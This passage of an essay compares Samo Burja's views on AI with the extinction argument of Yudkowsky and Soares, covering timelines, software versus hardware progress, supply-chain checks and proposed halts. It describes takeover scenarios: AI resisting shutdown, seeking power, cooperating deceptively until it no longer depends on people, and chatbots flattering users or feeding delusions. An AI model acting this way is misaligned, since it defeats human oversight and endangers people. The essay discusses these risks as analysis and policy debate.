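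Military AI worried him most. He said that Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, was "not just a movie" but "a Pentagon pitch deck". He expected weapons developers to train AI to win adversarial games and not to put safety first. He thought it predictable that an AI agent built this way might treat humanity as its enemy, and he named human extinction as a risk. He questioned whether alignment was a coherent problem, but he accepted that a misaligned AI could kill everyone, at least if people had trained it to fight.

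In 2024 Burja said he would bet on the company with the best AI scientists over the one with the most computing power, and he was certain that new architectures would improve on the transformer. By 2026 he had become much more interested in hardware and described a future of scaling, with large algorithmic leaps as the exception. If his earlier expectation was right, such leaps may be quite likely, and the supply chain is a weaker safeguard than he suggests.

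He also came to rate AI's abilities more highly. In 2024 he compared it to a high school intern and said that AI agents melted down "into incoherence". By 2026 he called AI coding "quite real". His views on export controls changed less than they seem to have. In 2024 he said the ban on selling advanced chips to China had come too late and was helping Chinese chipmakers by removing their best competitor. In 2026 he praised a different, earlier measure, the block on ASML's machines, without which he thinks the United States would have no lead in AI.

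In 2024 Burja offered to bet anyone that superintelligence would not arrive within five years, by September 2029. He conceded that trying to slow China down might make sense if it were that close. Shorter timelines would therefore weaken his case against the first step of Aschenbrenner's plan, but they would not make the offer to China more credible or make clear who "we" are.

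## Where he and Yudkowsky disagree, and what the evidence shows

In his 2026 interview on Buying Into the Singularity, Burja mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky only as the source of the old "brain in a box" picture. He doesn't address Yudkowsky's arguments there, so any comparison of the two is a reconstruction from what each has said separately.

Yudkowsky's best-known recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

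### The case for expecting extinction

Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until its output scores well. They don't choose the numbers themselves, and nobody can tell from them why the network behaves as it does. Soares calls such systems "grown rather than crafted" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview. When ChatGPT began flattering its users too much, he says, OpenAI couldn't find the faulty line of code and delete it, so the company instructed the model to stop, which largely didn't work.

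Training rewards behavior, and many different drives can produce the same behavior. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, and now it leads them to Oreos. Someone watching early humans reproduce successfully would have had little reason to predict birth control. Similarly, an AI that cares about people and an AI with some odd drive that happens to overlap with helpfulness would both look helpful in training. Soares therefore treats today's good behavior as weak evidence and pays more attention to the failures. For example, chatbots correctly say that someone with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, but in practice some have encouraged such people's delusions.

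MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, explains why the wrong goals would be lethal. To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to keep steering toward a result despite obstacles. People who try to switch it off or change its goal are obstacles, and more power and resources would help it with almost any goal. A superintelligence that used the world's resources for its own ends would kill people as a side effect, even if it didn't hate them. Stockfish, the chess program, similarly has no feelings about its opponents but never goes easy on them.

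Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. MIRI thinks that won't work for AI, because some problems will appear only once a system is powerful enough for a failure to be fatal. Its research leaders want an international halt, and they put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, identifies two more premises that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. They assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. But the reviewer accepts that people couldn't contain a hostile superintelligence, and compares human plans to do so to five-year-olds organizing a cookie raid.

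### A criticism and a reply

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the theory makes no testable predictions about present systems. They argue that if good behavior is no evidence of good motives, then a coworker who brings cookies to the office might as well be a poisoner. They have a stake in the debate because they run Mechanize, a company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world.

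They also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain, while gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think this makes it more like upbringing, which is fairly predictable. For example, a person from a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. They also don't see a sharp line between AI too weak to do harm and AI too strong to stop. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can find problems and fix them.

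In a point-by-point reply to the essay, LessWrong commenter S.K. argues that no present model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also disputes the essay's claim that AI failures are recognizably human, citing the fixation on spirals in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which nobody has explained well.

The reply explains why nobody has caught an AI plotting to kill everyone. But if weak systems would behave well whatever their goals, their good behavior isn't evidence for or against the theory, which justifies uncertainty rather than a 90 percent estimate. An AI in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe would provide a better test, because it could get away with some things but not others, provided it didn't recognize the test. Barnett and colleagues' comparison with upbringing is also incomplete, since a child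 learns moral rules with a human brain and an AI doesn't.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Burja has the most to say about the third.

### Software or industry

Yudkowsky had a version of this dispute in 2008 with Robin Hanson, the economist behind the Great Filter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people building on each other's inventions over decades. Burja's account of AI, with its turbines and mirrors, is closer to Hanson's. (Hanson has also come to rank cultural decline above AI takeover as a danger.)

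Recent evidence from inside the labs suggests that software contributes more to AI progress than Burja thinks. Jared Kaplan, who has seen the data as Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

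Rough arithmetic shows how small that is. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, would need about 8,000 years to do 10^26 operations, so 32,000 such chips could finish in three months. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 48 megawatts, or a twentieth of the power of a one-gigawatt data center.

But the final training run uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. Researchers also use computers to test ideas, most of which fail, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account therefore supports the idea of a "brain in a data center" much better than that of a brain in a basement.

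The independent evaluator METR looked at whether AI is already speeding up that research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is evidence for recursive self-improvement, though not yet for an explosion, which would require the speed-up to keep growing. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

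Companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers, which supports Burja, because the spending would be strange if they expected clever code to make the hardware unnecessary. But they also need data centers to serve their customers, so the spending shows that they expect to sell a great deal of AI, not how much hardware a superintelligence needs.

The most likely scenario, then, is fast progress in software on top of a large and growing stock of hardware. MIRI's argument is compatible with this, since it doesn't depend on AI advancing with little hardware. *The Problem* even says that giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

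It counts more strongly against Burja's safeguard, the supply chain. He concedes that the supply chain would offer less protection after a sudden leap in software, but steady progress would have the same effect. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, their efficiency would rise a hundredfold in a little over four years, without developers ordering any more turbines.

### Who the checks would restrain

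Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and agrees with Yudkowsky on nearly everything important, distinguishes two kinds of disaster in the 2026 interview *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*: an AI that faithfully serves a bad owner, and an AI that serves nobody. He thinks the second is more likely.

Burja's supply-chain checks are designed to restrain a bad owner, whom a chipmaker or a government can refuse to supply. An AI that served nobody would also depend on people at first, for electricity, chips and repairs, so the checks would restrain it to some extent. But it would have every reason to cooperate until it no longer needed them, and until then its suppliers would see nothing wrong. Burja hopes the people in the supply chain will push for benevolence, but they can do so only if they know there is a problem. Shapira expects a superintelligence to direct large numbers of people,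 in which case some of the suppliers might be working for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the extra time gained from a slow, industrial route to superintelligence would help much. They imagine people trying to enslave young dragons, in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, once they are mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter, while real AI models have become much easier to control over successive versions. The analogy also leaves out what the owners might learn while the dragons grow, though extra years help only if people use them to solve the problem.

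Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects a gradual takeoff but still fears the result. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone built human-level AI, somebody would build a slightly worse version that would already transform the world. He wrote that his main disagreement with believers in a fast takeoff was about what would happen before superintelligence, not after. Yudkowsky objected to this framing.

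In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano isn't a perfect example, because he now talks about an intelligence explosion too.

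Shapira gives a 50 percent chance of doom by 2050. He gives only a 10 percent chance of "foom", an explosive takeoff, in the next year or two, but he does expect AI to make a sudden jump at some point, after which it will no longer be reliably helpful.

### Timing

The decline in Burja's 2021 essay takes generations, but MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out smarter-than-human AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Shapira thinks there is a 40 percent chance of an AI that nobody can control by the early 2030s. All of them were already worried about AI, so they aren't a representative sample. The bet Burja offered in 2024, against superintelligence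 by September 2029, would be a direct test, and that date is less than three years away.

The timing affects how plausible his 70 percent is. Shapira, who also calls himself a nuclear doomer, puts the risk of a nuclear war that returns humanity to the Stone Age at 1 percent a year. If that were the only danger, the chance of a collapse would be about 5 percent over five years and 21 percent by 2050. It would take 120 years to reach 70 percent, and reaching it in ten would require a risk of more than 11 percent a year.

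If superintelligence is several generations away, slow decay has plenty of time to prevent it, but if it is ten years away, slow decay can't account for much of Burja's 70 percent. In that case, either AI progress stalls for some other reason, or most of the 70 percent has to come from fast disasters, such as a war or the misuse of early AI. Because Burja counts the misuse of early AI, a shorter timeline makes his forecast more of a warning about AI and brings it closer to Yudkowsky's.

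Slow decay could still matter on a short timeline, because society would have to deal with superintelligence using the institutions it has now. If Burja is right that few of them work, that is a problem even if they decay no further.

### Better institutions or a halt

Burja proposes building institutions that work and keeping power spread among many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced much like nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

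MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says governments would first have to identify everyone capable of advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a small number of monitored sites, and set up a chain of command that could order a shutdown. MIRI (2024) adds that countries would have to stop treating AI as a competition. Enforcement might ultimately involve force. Shapira says that Yudkowsky's much-quoted remark about airstrikes on data centers concerned a party that broke an international treaty and refused to shut down peacefully.

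All of this requires institutions that work as intended. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centers, governments would have to act on their reports, and both would have to keep doing so after the system's founders retired. Burja's work gives reasons to doubt each of these. The Argument's reviewer raises a more immediate problem, which is that the United States can't even stop the sale of its own advanced chips to China.

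But a halt would need only a few well-placed institutions to work, not most of them, and the chip industry is unusually concentrated. Burja himself praises the US block on ASML's machines and thinks somebody in the government understood the stakes. A treaty could use the same bottleneck.

His stronger objection would probably be about power, as it was when he criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan in 2024. An authority that could inspect and close any data center in the world would be hard for anyone to restrain. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about extinction, creating that authority would be worth the risk, since people can recover from a bad government. If they are wrong, the world would have created a dangerous authority for nothing.

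Progress in software threatens both remedies. backslashN argues that Kaplan's figures weaken the case for treaties based on monitoring large computers, because computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough. The figures also weaken the case for Burja's supply chain remedy, because suppliers, like inspectors, can restrain a developer only while it needs a lot of hardware.

Other proposals fall between the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss doesn't reflect the later training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Such limits would address a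 weakness in Burja's position: a company with close rivals would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

Christiano, as Patel summarizes him, wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. With a rival close behind, the American labs then couldn't risk stopping, even if their own models showed warning signs. This conflicts directly with Burja's view. He likes that secrets spread between AI companies because it stops any of them from getting far ahead.

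### Two different probabilities

Burja puts the chance that this civilization reaches superintelligence at 30 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with the chance of surviving it. Someone could be pessimistic about both. The Argument's reviewer comes close to this position, guessing that the title of their book is true but that the labs' current projects will fall well short of a general superintelligence.

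The chance of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence is the chance of reaching superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then goes wrong. The figures below are only illustrative. The 30 percent is Burja's, and the 90 percent chance of catastrophe is based loosely on MIRI's estimate for a world without a strong policy response. The other inputs are invented for contrast.

| Chance of reaching superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Chance of reaching it and dying | Chance of reaching it and surviving |
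|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |

With Burja's 30 percent, the danger from superintelligence ranges from 3 to 27 percent in these examples, not counting the early AI disasters in his other 70 percent. His doubts about reaching superintelligence lower his estimate of the danger, but that estimate can be small only if he also thinks superintelligence would probably be safe.

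The two probabilities are also connected, because better institutions would affect both. Suppose they raised the chance of reaching superintelligence from 30 to 60 percent and cut the chance that it would be catastrophic from 90 to 70 percent. The chance of reaching superintelligence and surviving would rise from 3 to 18 percent, but the chance of dying from it would also rise, from 27 to 42 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse extinction is than a collapse from which people might recover.
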